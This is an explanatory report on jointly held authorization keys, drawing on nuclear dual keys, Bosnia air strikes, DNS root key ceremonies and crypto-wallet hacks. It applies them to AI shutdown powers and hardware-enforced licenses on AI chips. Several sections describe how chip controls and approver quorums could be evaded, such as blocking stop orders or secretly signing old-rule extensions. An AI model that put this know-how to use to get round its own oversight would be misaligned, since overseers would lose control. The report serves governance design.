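The American veto was weaker, because a key offers limited protection when its holder is alone among the other side's staff. The original plan was to store the warheads separately, so the missiles would need at least 24 hours to get ready. But British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 it was decided to mount the warheads permanently. An American complained in a memo that "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys". That same year an RAF officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway. Engineers corrected the fault in all the missiles, but another launch officer recalled that finding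 ways around the dual key was "a game we all played". The Thors never got PALs, and Twigge and Scott think a British crew might have been able to arm one in a crisis.

Britain's veto was solid, but it covered only the launch of the 60 Thor missiles, so using it might not have kept the country out of a nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the head of Bomber Command put 59 of the missiles on 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without asking the Americans, since preparing a missile did not require the American key. The United States had about 5,000 warheads that could strike the Soviet Union. President Kennedy promised to speak to Macmillan before doing anything drastic, but the top official at the Foreign Office warned that this did not mean Britain would be consulted.

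### One state's bombs, another's aircraft

NATO still has an unequal version of this arrangement. The United States keeps an estimated 100 B61 nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey and has fitted them with PALs, according to Majnemer (2025). In wartime, allied aircraft would deliver some of the bombs and American forces the rest. The allies could act only after the United States authorized it, and NATO describes American control and custody of the weapons as "absolute".

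The United States can veto the use of any of the weapons. An ally can refuse to let its own pilots fly, but it has no code that would stop an American crew from using the other bombs. In June 2026 the United States was exploring whether to bring in more allies, according to Kurdistan24's *U.S. Weighs Expanding European Nuclear Footprint to Anchor NATO Commitments*, which relays a Financial Times report. New members would add aircraft and bases but would not hold the codes.

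### Two organizations over Bosnia

The war in Bosnia began in April 1992, and UN peacekeepers went there mainly to help deliver aid. In 1993 the Security Council declared Srebrenica, Sarajevo and four other places "safe areas" and told the peacekeepers to deter attacks on them. The Secretary-General estimated that this would take about 34,000 troops. The Council authorized 7,600 and relied on NATO aircraft to help make up the difference.

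The United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999) is the fullest account of what followed. It was submitted by Secretary-General Kofi Annan, who had run UN peacekeeping during much of the war and so was partly judging his own work.

Under the "dual key" of August 1993, air strikes in Bosnia needed the consent of both the UN's force commander and NATO's southern commander, and each also needed authority from his own organization. The two organizations disagreed from the start about what the strikes were for. NATO wanted to make Bosnian Serb forces lift their siege of Sarajevo, while UN officials worried that the Serbs would take revenge on peacekeepers.

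UN officers gave the threat of strikes part of the credit when Serb forces left two mountains near Sarajevo that August. The first actual request, in March 1994, led to no strike because approval took too long. A month later, when Serb forces attacked the safe area of Gorazde, both organizations agreed to act. American jets destroyed an artillery command post, and the shelling stopped until the next day. A second air attack brought three days of relative quiet, which ended when the Serbs took about 150 UN personnel hostage.

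Each organization also blocked the other. After a Serb missile brought down a NATO aircraft near Gorazde, NATO's southern commander refused to approve more attacks on small battlefield targets. NATO also turned down a UN commander's proposal to bomb Bosnian government forces that had broken agreements. In November 1994 NATO wanted to destroy an airfield used for attacks on the safe area of Bihac, but the UN let it hit only the runway, not the planes. NATO was then reluctant to attack the Serbs around Bihac without first knocking out their air defenses. UN commanders thought that would amount to going to war, so no strike was acceptable to both organizations.

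### Six days in July 1995

By the summer of 1995, a request had to go through several UN offices before NATO could act on it. The Dutch battalion in Srebrenica sent it to a regional headquarters in Tuzla, which passed it to Sarajevo and then Zagreb. There the force commander, General Bernard Janvier, advised Yasushi Akashi, the Secretary-General's special representative, who normally made the decision.

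Bosnian Serb forces attacked on July 6 and fired tank rounds at a Dutch observation post. The Dutch commander asked for close air support, meaning air attacks on forces directly threatening friendly troops. The headquarters in Tuzla agreed. The chief of staff in Sarajevo discouraged the request because he thought it did not meet Janvier's criteria, which allowed air power only as a last resort. He discouraged another request on July 8, and the Serbs took the post that afternoon. The next day, an aide in Zagreb could truthfully say that no request had arrived.

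On the evening of July 9, Janvier and Akashi ordered the Dutch to block the southern approach to the town and warned the Serbs that attacking this position would bring NATO aircraft. The Serbs went around the position. The United Nations account suggests that they may have read the warning as permission to attack everyone else. In 1993, an earlier force commander had argued against publishing exact criteria for air strikes, predicting that the warring parties would stay just below them.

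Serb infantry appeared above the town on the evening of July 10. Tuzla and Sarajevo both approved a new request, but Janvier decided to wait until morning because it was dark and NATO might hit the wrong people. The Dutch commander agreed that aircraft would not help then, though he wanted them ready at 6 a.m.

At about seven the next morning, the Dutch were in their bunkers, expecting a massive NATO air strike, but their superiors were waiting for them to report a new attack and ask for help. A request reached Sarajevo at around ten, possibly after a delay over the wrong form or a broken fax line. The planes had been in the air since six and had to return to Italy for fuel. Akashi approved the request at 12:17 p.m. By 2:07 a Serb flag was flying over a bakery in the town, and at about 2:40 two aircraft dropped two bombs. The Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch hostages and shell the refugees.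 The Dutch defense minister asked Akashi to call off the planes, and he did.

Over the following days, Serb forces executed thousands of men and boys. In November 1999 the Red Cross still listed 7,336 people from Srebrenica as missing.

The United Nations counts at least three refused requests and possibly five. All the refusals it describes came from the UN's chain of command, while NATO had aircraft available. Participants at a conference of former decision-makers agreed that the cumbersome dual key had hampered an effective response, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015). It did, but most of the delay came from the layers of command behind the UN's key.

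It is harder to say whether earlier strikes would have saved the town. David Harland, a UN official who helped write the 1999 account, saw a prima facie case that the failure to use air power contributed "very largely" to the fall and the massacre, RFE/RL reported. Serb documents support him, suggesting that the attackers first had limited aims and decided to take the whole enclave only after advancing with unexpected ease. But the bombs at Gorazde had brought only a few days of relative quiet, and by July 9 the Dutch commander thought close air support was no longer feasible.

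### Why the UN held back

The UN's caution was reasonable in many ways. About 150 lightly armed Dutch soldiers, short of food and fuel because of a Serb blockade, faced some 2,000 Serbs with tanks and artillery. By the evening of July 9, the Serbs were holding 30 of the Dutch soldiers. In May, after NATO bombed ammunition bunkers near Sarajevo, Serb forces had captured or trapped more than 400 UN personnel and shown some of them on television, handcuffed to possible targets.

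Air strikes also endangered civilians far from the fighting. About 2.7 million people depended on UN aid, and a former UN commander in Bosnia said that whenever he called for strikes, movement across Serb-held territory stopped "and people died". UN officials also doubted that the Security Council had authorized them to join the war, and they feared they might not be able to withdraw their consent after turning their key. NATO's pilots took risks too, but the UN and the people it was feeding would bear most of the harm from a strike.

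Annan had shared this reluctance and still saw merit in it. But he concluded that officials had been wrong to say repeatedly in public that they would use air power only as a last resort, because air power was the only serious protection the safe areas had. The Serbs had learned that they could stop NATO's air attacks by frightening the UN into withholding its consent, without having to shoot down the aircraft.

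### The key moves to a general

After Srebrenica fell, the Secretary-General transferred the UN key from Akashi to Janvier, while NATO kept its own. On August 28 a mortar round killed 37 people in and around a Sarajevo market. Janvier was away on personal business, so the key had passed to General Rupert Smith, the UN commander in Sarajevo. In May Smith had asked for air strikes around the city, and Akashi had refused. This time Smith could decide himself, and he turned the key at about 8 p.m., nine hours after the attack. He did not consult his UN superiors or the countries that had supplied his troops, and UN headquarters found out six hours later.

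Delegation only partly explains how Smith could move so fast. The UN had spent two months pulling peacekeepers out of places where the Serbs could seize them. That day, Smith also hid his plans from the Serb commander so that the last exposed detachment could cross the border safely.

NATO began bombing at 3 a.m. on August 30, and UN artillery joined in. By September 3 civilians could drive into Sarajevo, and a ceasefire in October ended the war. Croatian and Bosnian government offensives also helped bring this about by changing the military balance on the ground.

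NATO's southern commander announced that the strikes would continue until he and the UN commander both judged that the threat to Sarajevo had ended. Read literally, this reversed the effect of the dual key. Either organization could have prevented the bombing, but once it began, either could prolong it by not agreeing that the threat had ended. Akashi wrote to the Bosnian Serb leader that UN officials were "not in a position to stop those operations".

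### Two keys for an AI shutdown

If Britain or the United States had refused to launch a Thor missile, it would have stayed on the ground, which is what both governments wanted on almost any day. In Bosnia, where the UN and NATO both had to approve air strikes, a refusal helped whoever was attacking. A jointly held power to order AI shutdowns would be closer to the Bosnian case, because a dangerous model keeps running while the holders disagree. If a security agency shared that power with a trade ministry, the ministry's interest in the industry's growth would make it well placed to stop a shutdown ordered out of spite, but might also lead it to block one that was urgently needed.

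Designers should therefore count everyone who can stall a request, including people who do not officially hold a key. If a request has to pass through five offices, and each independently approves 90% of justified requests, only 59% of justified requests would get through. Designers should also ask who would suffer if the target retaliated. An AI company with data centers in one key holder's country could threaten to close them, much as the Serbs used hostages to influence the UN.

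Delegation can restore speed, but it matters who holds the delegated key. Akashi and Smith served the same organization under the same Security Council resolutions, yet they gave opposite answers about bombing around Sarajevo. A rule that lets a deputy sign in an emergency should name the deputy in advance, and the other key holders should have a say in the choice. The rule should also specify whose consent is needed to continue the shutdown and whose is needed to end it.

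## How have civilian key-holding schemes worked and failed?

The best-documented civilian scheme for sharing control of a key protects the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. It has worked since 2010, though the organization that runs it could bypass its outside key holders if it had to. Other civilian schemes have failed, sometimes for ordinary reasons such as a cryptographer losing his key.

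### The key at the root of the internet

A forged DNS answer can send someone who types in their bank's address to a thief's computer. Signatures guard against this. The key for the root, the top level of DNS, authenticates the key for .org, which authenticates the key for example.org. Resolvers, the computers that look up names for users, store the public half of the root key and can use it to check the whole chain.

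ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names and addresses, manages the root key through an affiliate that operates as IANA. Four times a year, IANA holds a key ceremony at one of two secure sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. The participants use the root key to sign the keys that Verisign, which maintains the root's records, needs for daily signing. One ceremony normally covers three months of signing.

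IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 outside "crypto officers", seven for each site. They come from 13 countries, and only one is American. IANA invites them from among volunteers and excludes anyone directly affiliated with ICANN or Verisign.

At least three of a site's seven crypto officers must normally attend a key ceremony. Participants pass fingerprint and retinal scanners, and nobody may enter or leave until the work is done. One safe holds the equipment, including the hardware security modules that contain the root key. A second safe holds safe deposit boxes with smartcards in tamper-evident bags. Each box opens with two metal keys, one kept by IANA and the other by a crypto officer, according to APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021). Cards from three officers activate a module, which then produces the signatures.

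Every card has the PIN 11223344, which anyone can read in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). The protection comes from the locked boxes and the people watching. IANA streams ceremonies online and publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs, along with certificates from outside auditors.

A crypto officer carries a metal key, not a share of the root key. The module contains the whole root key and counts the cards, so the 3-of-7 rule depends on the module's software and IANA's locks.

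Another seven outsiders, the recovery key share holders, guard against the loss of every module. IANA keeps encrypted backups of the root key in its safes, and these holders have shares of the key that decrypts them. Decrypting a backup takes both access to IANA's safes and the shares of any five holders, so neither group can do it alone. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share. They must also travel to a site every five years to have their card tested or updated, according to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*.

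The scheme has survived many handovers. Only four of the 21 people who took these posts in 2010 still hold them. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky, one of the original recovery holders, died in 2021. Until his successor took over in 2022, the other six were still more than enough for a recovery.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On February 11, 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, IANA staff found that the lock on one of the safes had failed. A locksmith spent 20 hours drilling it out while staff took shifts guarding the room, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020). It was the first delay to a ceremony in ten years, and it did no harm because the existing signatures had not expired.

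The pandemic was more dangerous, because the officers lived all over the world and could no longer travel. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) ranked four options for the April ceremony. The first was to go ahead as planned. The second was to use only the three US-based officers for the Virginia site, which left no margin if one fell ill. The third was to have staff run the ceremony in Los Angeles, and the last was to stop signing the root and ask resolver operators everywhere to turn off their signature checks. If ICANN did nothing, the signatures would expire in July and names would stop resolving across much of the internet.

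ICANN chose to have four officers send their metal keys by courier in tamper-evident bags, each to a different employee. The officers then watched online as staff opened the boxes. The seven people in the building produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year.

The plan was sensible and ICANN carried it out openly, but the officers could have done little to stop it. An internal ICANN committee had revised the rules on April 6, ten days before the board approved the plan. Staff could have drilled the boxes even without the couriered keys. IANA (2020) noted in a presentation that it had already drilled the boxes of two representatives who resigned, and that nobody had clearly defined when a ceremony could go ahead without the usual minimum of outsiders. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure*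 (2025) still allows drilling when officers are unavailable and time is short, provided that staff film it.

The outsiders make it hard for ICANN to misuse the key secretly, but they cannot stop ICANN from using it openly. This is probably the right choice for the DNS, since a missed signature could do far more damage than an irregular one that everybody can see. An AI shutdown power split to prevent capture would need to put blocking misuse ahead of ensuring that the power can always be used.

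### Replacing the root key

Changing the root key is harder than using it, because resolvers worldwide must first receive the new public key. IANA published the new key on January 11, 2025. Many resolvers automatically check for a new key signed by the old one and accept it after 30 days. According to ICANN, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the new key before the switch.

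The new key took over on October 11, 2026. Four days later ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS (*ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026). The old key no longer signs anything, but resolvers still trust it. IANA plans to revoke it on January 11, 2027, and remove it on March 22 (*Trust Anchors and Rollovers*).

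IANA aims to replace the key every three years, but the old one had been in use for eight. The pandemic delayed the work, and then a move to new security modules forced IANA to abandon a replacement it had created in 2023 and make another.

The key replacement worked on a vast number of machines that IANA doesn't own, which is encouraging for anyone who might have to replace the public keys in AI chips. But the new key took 21 months to go from publication to use, and resolver operators had every reason to cooperate, while the owner of a restricted AI chip might not.

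### One lost key and no election result

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly society for cryptographers, elects its officers with an online system called Helios. Voters encrypt their ballots, and trustees must combine their keys to decrypt the result. The 2025 election had three trustees, and decryption required all three, so that no two could secretly read votes or decide the outcome.

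One trustee in an IACR election lost his private key. IACR (2025) called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and announced that nobody could recover the election result. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) names the trustee as Moti Yung, who had helped develop the method of refreshing key shares in 1991. Yung resigned as a trustee, and the association voided the election and reran it from November 21 to December 20.

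It also adopted a 2-of-3 rule and promised the trustees a clear written procedure. If each trustee independently has a 1% chance of losing a key, the chance of another failed election drops from about 3% to 0.03%. But readers of Schneier's blog pointed out that any two trustees can now do what the old rule was meant to prevent. One reader suggested 3-of-5, which would stop two colluding trustees and still work after two lost keys. That requires two more reliable volunteers, who may be hard for a scholarly society to find but shouldn't be for a government.

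The IACR lost a month and was embarrassed, but it could start again because its board had the authority to call a new election and the members could vote again. A group that lost the only keys able to renew AI chips' operating licenses would have no such remedy unless the designers had provided one.

### Three signers and a false screen

On February 21, 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit set out to move some ether, Ethereum's currency, from long-term storage to a wallet for daily use. The storage wallet was a program on the Ethereum network that carried out only instructions with enough signatures. Three authorized people, the last of them chief executive Ben Zhou, looked over the transfer and signed it. Soon afterwards, thieves took about $1.5 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea.

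The thieves took Bybit's funds without stealing its keys. They broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the wallet software, and used the developer's access to alter the code on Safe's website. The altered code worked normally for most customers. When Bybit's staff opened their wallet, the code displayed the transfer they expected but sent a different transaction to the devices that held their keys. That transaction replaced the program that ran the wallet with one the thieves controlled. Once the three signers had approved it, the thieves could empty the wallet without further signatures.

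The cryptography worked, but the three signers had validly approved a change of control that they thought was a routine payment. Each signer's hardware device could have served as a second check, but it did not show the transaction in a form a person could easily understand, so all three relied on the same website. A fourth or fifth signer using that website would probably have approved the transaction too.

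### Nine keys and one break-in

Ronin, a network built for the online game Axie Infinity, held the players' cryptocurrency under a 5-of-9 rule. Nine computers called validators each had a key, and any five could approve a withdrawal. But the game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the validators.

The Axie DAO, a separate body, held another key. In November 2021 it let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to cope with a surge of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. When hackers broke into Sky Mavis in March 2022, they got its four keys and used the old permission to obtain a fifth signature. They took roughly $600 million, and the FBI again blamed North Korea. Sky Mavis found out six days later, after a user complained that they couldn't withdraw money.

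In the earlier example with independent holders, a 5-of-9 rule cut the chance of misuse from 10% for a single holder to 0.09%. If one break-in yields five keys, the chance rises back to at least 10%.

Sky Mavis responded by raising the threshold to eight. That would have stopped these hackers, but it meant that everyone's money could be frozen if any two validators were unavailable. The company also promised to move some of the keys to other organizations, which addressed the underlying problem that one company controlled too many of them.

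### Two offices of one government

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen when they had legal authority. Every chip had its own key, and two agencies would each keep one part of a copy of that key. Investigators would need both parts to decrypt a call.

The split was mathematically sound because one part, like one of Shamir's shares, revealed nothing about the key. A corrupt clerk at either agency, acting alone, therefore could not have listened to anyone.

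In 1994 the administration chose NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and an office of the Treasury Department to each hold one part of the key. Critics objected that both answered to the president, as did the FBI, which wanted to use the keys, and the National Security Agency, which had designed the encryption. The Treasury also had its own law enforcement agencies. A president determined to eavesdrop on an opponent would have had to pressure two subordinates instead of one. Some critics wanted a court or a private organization to hold one of the parts.

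The agencies were also supposed to release the key parts without judging whether a wiretap was justified. Investigators would only have to certify that they had legal authority, usually a court order. A judge might well have examined the case earlier, but the key holders would check only the paperwork, much as a missile crew checks a launch code.

Nobody learned how the two agencies would have behaved under pressure, because hardly anyone outside government bought the Clipper chip and the government soon abandoned the plan. Meanwhile, the researcher Matt Blaze had found a way to bypass the escrow. Clipper devices sent each call with a data field that investigators needed to find the right key, but the receiving chip checked that field with only a 16-bit checksum. A modified device could try random fields until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average. The call would still be encrypted,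 but the escrowed keys would be useless for decrypting it. People the government wanted to monitor could therefore have avoided the key holders, however carefully it had chosen them.

### Elected signers with emergency powers

Arbitrum, a network that processes Ethereum transactions more cheaply, gives emergency powers to a 12-member Security Council. If someone finds a dangerous flaw, any nine members can change the network's software immediately. Ordinary changes take effect after delays that give users time to object or withdraw their money. After an emergency, the council has to explain publicly what it did.

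Arbitrum's token holders elect the members and can remove them. Under the constitution they adopted in 2023, they chose six members every six months, and no more than three members could be associated with the same organization. A faction that won all six seats in one election would still be three signatures short of what emergency action requires, and would have to win more seats six months later. It could block emergency action, though, because any four members can do that by refusing to sign.

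This council is much closer to a split oversight power than the ICANN ceremony is, because its members decide whether to act and use their own keys to do it. But votes are proportional to tokens, so a few rich holders can strongly influence who gets elected. The council also protects a network whose users mostly want it to succeed. A company facing an AI shutdown order would have much more reason to lobby the signers or finance their campaigns.

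### Practices for AI key holders

An authority that splits an AI oversight power should count how many organizations control the keys, including any with permission to sign for someone else. Such permissions should expire automatically. If Sky Mavis's permission to sign for another holder had expired in December 2021, the hackers would have had only four of the five signatures they needed. At least some holders should be outside the executive branch and keep their signing devices in their own buildings, where a ministry can't drill open the boxes that hold them.

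Each holder needs an independent way to read an order before signing it. At ICANN ceremonies, participants compare a hash, a short fingerprint of the request, before they use the root key. AI key holders could do the same with software from different suppliers, and confirm by telephone which model the order names and what the order would do. Comparing fingerprints gives no protection if everyone gets them from the same compromised website.

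Orders that change the rules or replace the key holders should also have a waiting period. Bybit's signers gave away control of the wallet in a transaction that took effect immediately. Even a two-day delay might have given someone time to notice. A change of key holders, unlike an emergency shutdown, can nearly always wait.

Lost keys are easier to plan for. A 3-of-5 rule with trained substitutes and a yearly check that every key still works would have saved the IACR's election. The check should include a practice signature, because a holder may still have the right device but it may no longer work.

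The authority should also decide in advance what happens when too few holders can be reached. ICANN had about two months to revise its rules in 2020, but an AI emergency might allow only hours. Any fallback should automatically alert the absent holders and the public when it is used, and it should never allow anyone to install a new set of keys.

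## How would split authorization work on AI chips?

Researchers have described in some detail how an AI chip could require signatures from several parties before it runs, but according to Ansari, nobody had built a prototype by April 2026. The designs differ mainly in what the signatures permit, which might be a single training run, another week of operation, or a change to the rules the chips enforce.

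### From a start switch to a weekly signature

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues proposed a shared start switch that would require every party to sign each training run in advance. They called the idea speculative and thought only extreme risks might justify it. Unlike the nuclear locks they compared it to, the switch would keep any one party from acting alone.

Split authorization would also let any one party block a run. Sastry and colleagues worried about this because rules that give many people a veto have often held up useful projects, including some that would have served the rules' aims. For example, a regulator afraid of blame might refuse to approve a large training run meant to produce a safer model.

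Signers would need to know what they were approving, but developers have good reason to keep new training methods secret. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing anything else. A developer could perhaps prove that a training run would stay under a certain size. Signers still wouldn't know whether the finished model would be dangerous, which is harder to determine.

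In *d/acc*, a January 2025 blog post, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed that industrial AI chips, but not consumer hardware, should need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. This would avoid the need to judge individual runs. Each week's signatures would work for all the chips or for none, so the three bodies could not switch off a rival's chips and leave an ally's running. He intended this as an emergency pause that could cut the world's computing power by 90% or more for a year or two.

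This design offers strong protection against favoritism. An official with a grudge against one company would have to switch off every other company's chips too, along with any that hospitals and the army relied on. For the same reason, the design is almost useless against a single dangerous model. Since all three bodies have to sign, any one of them could also pause most of the world's AI by not signing.

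### An operating license, step by step

Suppose a chip built to Petrie's off-switch design needs licenses signed by any three of five key holders. When someone turns the chip on, a small controller collects the random numbers from the chip's security blocks, about 10 kilobytes in all, and the owner sends them to the key holders.

Each holder then decides whether to sign. Petrie doesn't specify how they should decide, but they might check whether anyone has reported the chip stolen or whether its owner is under a shutdown order. The signatures can come back by satellite link or on a storage device carried into the building. The route doesn't have to be secure, because each block relies only on its own check of the signatures.

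That check has to count distinct signers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a procedure for software updates that would also work for licenses. The chip goes through the signatures one at a time, skips any from a signer who isn't on its list or whom it has already counted, and stops when it reaches the required number. If it didn't skip duplicates, one holder could authorize the chip alone by signing three times.

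Three valid signatures raise the block's allowance of operations, but turning the chip off erases whatever is left. A data center couldn't restart after a power cut until three holders had signed new licenses for its chips, so the holders would need somebody on duty at all hours.

They would also need machines to do the signing. Petrie considers a million chips with a thousand blocks each, renewing twice a day. That comes to two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second, each with three signatures, which is far too many for a judge to read. In practice, the holders would decide only when their machines should stop signing, and each machine's key would have to be online all the time, unlike the DNS root key, which stays in a safe between ceremonies. One remedy would be to combine all of a data center's requests into a single tree of hashes. Three signatures would then cover the whole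 tree, and each block would check that its own number was in it. The blocks would need a little more circuitry, but people could again look at what they were signing.

The random numbers tie each license to one block on one chip, so the holders can renew one company's licenses and refuse another's, a power Buterin wanted to withhold. A signature that works on every chip would have to contain a date instead, and each chip would need a clock that its owner could not turn back, because otherwise the owner could use the same signature forever. A designer more or less has to choose between trusting the clock and trusting the holders to treat companies equally. The dated version would also suit military and other isolated data centers better. Licenses could come in through a one-way link and no data would have to leave, whereas Petrie concedes that sending out even 10 kilobytes may worry their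 operators.

### Why not just send a stop signal?

Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring license the only reliable kind of remote off switch, because a chip's owner controls which messages reach the chip. A signed order to stop would be much simpler than a constant stream of licenses, but the owner could block it by unplugging a cable. Blocking licenses would only shut the chip down.

Expiry also helps when chips go missing. Aarne and Petrie point out that a government could move chips to a secret site and claim to have lost them. If the key holders refuse to license the missing chips, it matters much less whether the government is telling the truth.

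Waiting for a license to expire is slow. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, which gives engineers time to repair a broken connection but also lets a dangerous model keep running for days. A sensible system would probably combine expiring licenses with signed stop orders. A stop order would halt the chips of every owner who let it through, and the other chips would stop when their licenses expired a few days later. Stop orders would need a quorum too, because if chips obeyed a single official's order, that official would regain the power that the license had divided.

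### A processor that enforces rules

An operating license can turn a chip on or off, but it can't distinguish weather forecasting from training a dangerous model. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is meant to make some of these distinctions. David Dalrymple came up with the concept, and he, Petrie, Onni Aarne and Nora Ammann developed it further in 2025.

Its security processor, called a guarantee processor, tracks what the AI chip does. It could, for example, count the computation that goes into a model. Each processor would attach a record to the data it sends out, listing how much work each chip had contributed so far. Listing the chips separately prevents work from being counted twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and passes it back. If the chips only kept running totals, A would add B's total of 3,000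 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the true figure is 3,000. The processor could allow training without a license until the total for a model reached a limit, then block further training unless the developer had one.

If sensors in the tamper-proof enclosure detect an attempt to break in, the device erases its secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently ruin the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this self-destruct system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Shared control depends on this separation, because otherwise anyone who found a way to send the trigger could disable the chip without any signatures.

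The parties also have to trust whoever makes the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing it with random samples of finished chips. They also suggest fitting three processors from different manufacturers and acting on any result that two of them produce, which amounts to a 2-of-3 rule inside the device.

Even a perfect guarantee processor would have access only to the computation. If a model is searching a program for security flaws, the processor can't detect whether the user plans to fix or exploit them. People would still have to make that judgment, using information from outside the chip.

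### Changing the rules

In the basic scheme that Aarne and Petrie describe, every member of a small group of approvers has to sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules also expires, so an owner can't avoid stricter rules by refusing to install them. The first versions might last one month instead of three, to let engineers fix mistakes quickly.

Licenses could also force updates. Each license could specify the oldest version of the rules it works with, and a chip with an older version would stop. Petrie and Aarne note that the license period limits how fast a new rule can take effect, because an owner with a fresh three-month license can ignore the rule for three months. Petrie and Aarne would also let approvers set different thresholds for different changes, so adjusting a number within an agreed range could take fewer signatures than rewriting the whole system.

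With expiring rules, every chip would stop if the approvers couldn't agree on the next version before the current one ran out. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of approvers, perhaps even one, extend the current version.

But this makes cheating possible. For example, five approvers could all sign stricter rules in March, and one of them could also secretly sign an extension of the old rules. That approver could then install the extension in a data center the others don't know about. The chips there would have a valid signature, and nothing on them would show that stricter rules exist.

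Requiring more signatures for an extension makes cheating harder, but it brings back the original problem that approvers could stop all the chips by refusing to extend. If an extension takes three of the five signatures, three approvers would have to cheat together to get one, but any three could also block it.

Aarne and Petrie suggest two technical measures. Chips could prove to outsiders which version they are running and block any return to an older one, though a cheater could claim that the chips in question were lost in transit. Alternatively, each approver's key could stay inside a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two versions for the same period.

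The second suggestion conflicts with the usual advice to keep backups, because an approver with a spare device could sign the new rules on one device and the extension on the other. Petrie and Aarne accept that proving an update was never signed would probably take evidence from every device that contains the key. Buterin mentions an idea that might help, which is for chips to require proof that the signatures had been published on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. An approver could still sign an extension, but not in secret.

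### Limits on future rules

A faction that captures enough approvers can write any rules it likes. Dalrymple's original concept would have prevented this by permanently restricting later rules. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could do this, because engineers would have to define terms like "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to detect one, and do so correctly on the first try.

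A baseline ruleset is a more modest protection. It is a short list of things a chip may always do, even after its license or rules expire. The chip might be allowed to run anything as part of a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside, or to run particular models that the authorities had already approved as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. It would also make deadlock among the approvers less frightening, since a hospital's approved diagnostic model would keep working in the meantime.

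However, nobody could force owners to update the baseline, so a loophole in it would last as long as the chips did. An approved model could also turn out to be dangerous years later. The limits are hard to set because a baseline that allows more protects users better but leaves less for the approvers to control.

A ratchet is a rule that lets later versions become more permissive but never stricter. The easiest way to build one is to make updates optional, because owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. A ratchet would suit governments that responded to a major accident by banning nearly all large workloads and then allowing them one type at a time. Captured approvers could not use it to impose stricter rules on anyone, but they could still loosen the rules for a dangerous project of their own, so it protects against oppression much better than against recklessness. Making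 updates optional also lets owners decline security fixes.

### Thousands of switches or one strong box

Unlike the flexHEG, which puts its defenses in one place, Petrie's embedded off-switch, published five months later, spreads security blocks across the chip. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Requiring three signatures instead of one should add little to each block's size, because the same circuit can check them one after another.

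Ansari thinks the estimate of 40,000 transistors leaves little room for the protections found in bank cards and payment terminals. He considers a single enclosure easier to harden, but it is also a single point of failure. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the chip would slow down if all its data passed through a guarantee processor.

A flexHEG update can change the list of approvers, whereas Petrie's design wires the public keys permanently into the chip. This prevents anyone from quietly adding a key, but also from replacing a lost one. Suppose a 3-of-5 rule in which each private key has a 2% chance per year of being lost for good. Over five years, there is about a 0.8% chance of losing three or more keys, which would leave every chip permanently unusable. That risk is far too high for hardware on which whole industries might depend. If each holder kept one backup with the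 same independent risk of loss, the chance would fall to less than one in 100,000.

Petrie therefore recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places, with the keys in hardware security modules under strict physical protection. Each backup is another target for theft, which is a good reason to combine backups with a quorum. He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a theft would expose only some of them. He doesn't discuss the political risk this creates. If one country's chips all came from the same batch, the key holders could switch off all of that country's chips by retiring a single set of keys.

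To guard against a broken signature algorithm, Petrie would include some blocks that use different algorithms and some that use no cryptography. A block without cryptography would contain thousands of secret random bits and require a few dozen of them each time. These blocks are hard to put under a group's control, because anyone with a copy of the bits can supply them. Giving each key holder the bits for a separate set of blocks would give every holder a veto, because the chip needs nearly all its blocks to work.

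### What exists in late 2026

Many of the parts needed for split authorization are already in use. Ansari notes that the H100 has secret keys built in at the factory, checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware (its basic software), and can prove to a remote computer how it is configured. It also has counters that track how much computation it does. Nvidia added the security features to protect customers who share a cloud data center, but did not design them to withstand an owner who physically tampers with the chip.

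In his April 2026 review, Ansari rated each mechanism as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. He rated embedded off-switches, flexHEGs and hardware-enforced licenses as requiring research and development, and multi-party control of training runs as speculative. He lists several unanswered questions about multi-party control, including who would choose the signers, how they would manage their keys, what would happen if one didn't respond, and how much delay the approvals would add.

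Those questions are mostly about institutions. The cryptography is much more mature, since checking three signatures instead of one takes only a few extra lines of code, and cryptocurrency wallets do it every day. The difficult engineering problem is making a chip that its owner can't tamper with, and a chip with one key holder would need that just as much.

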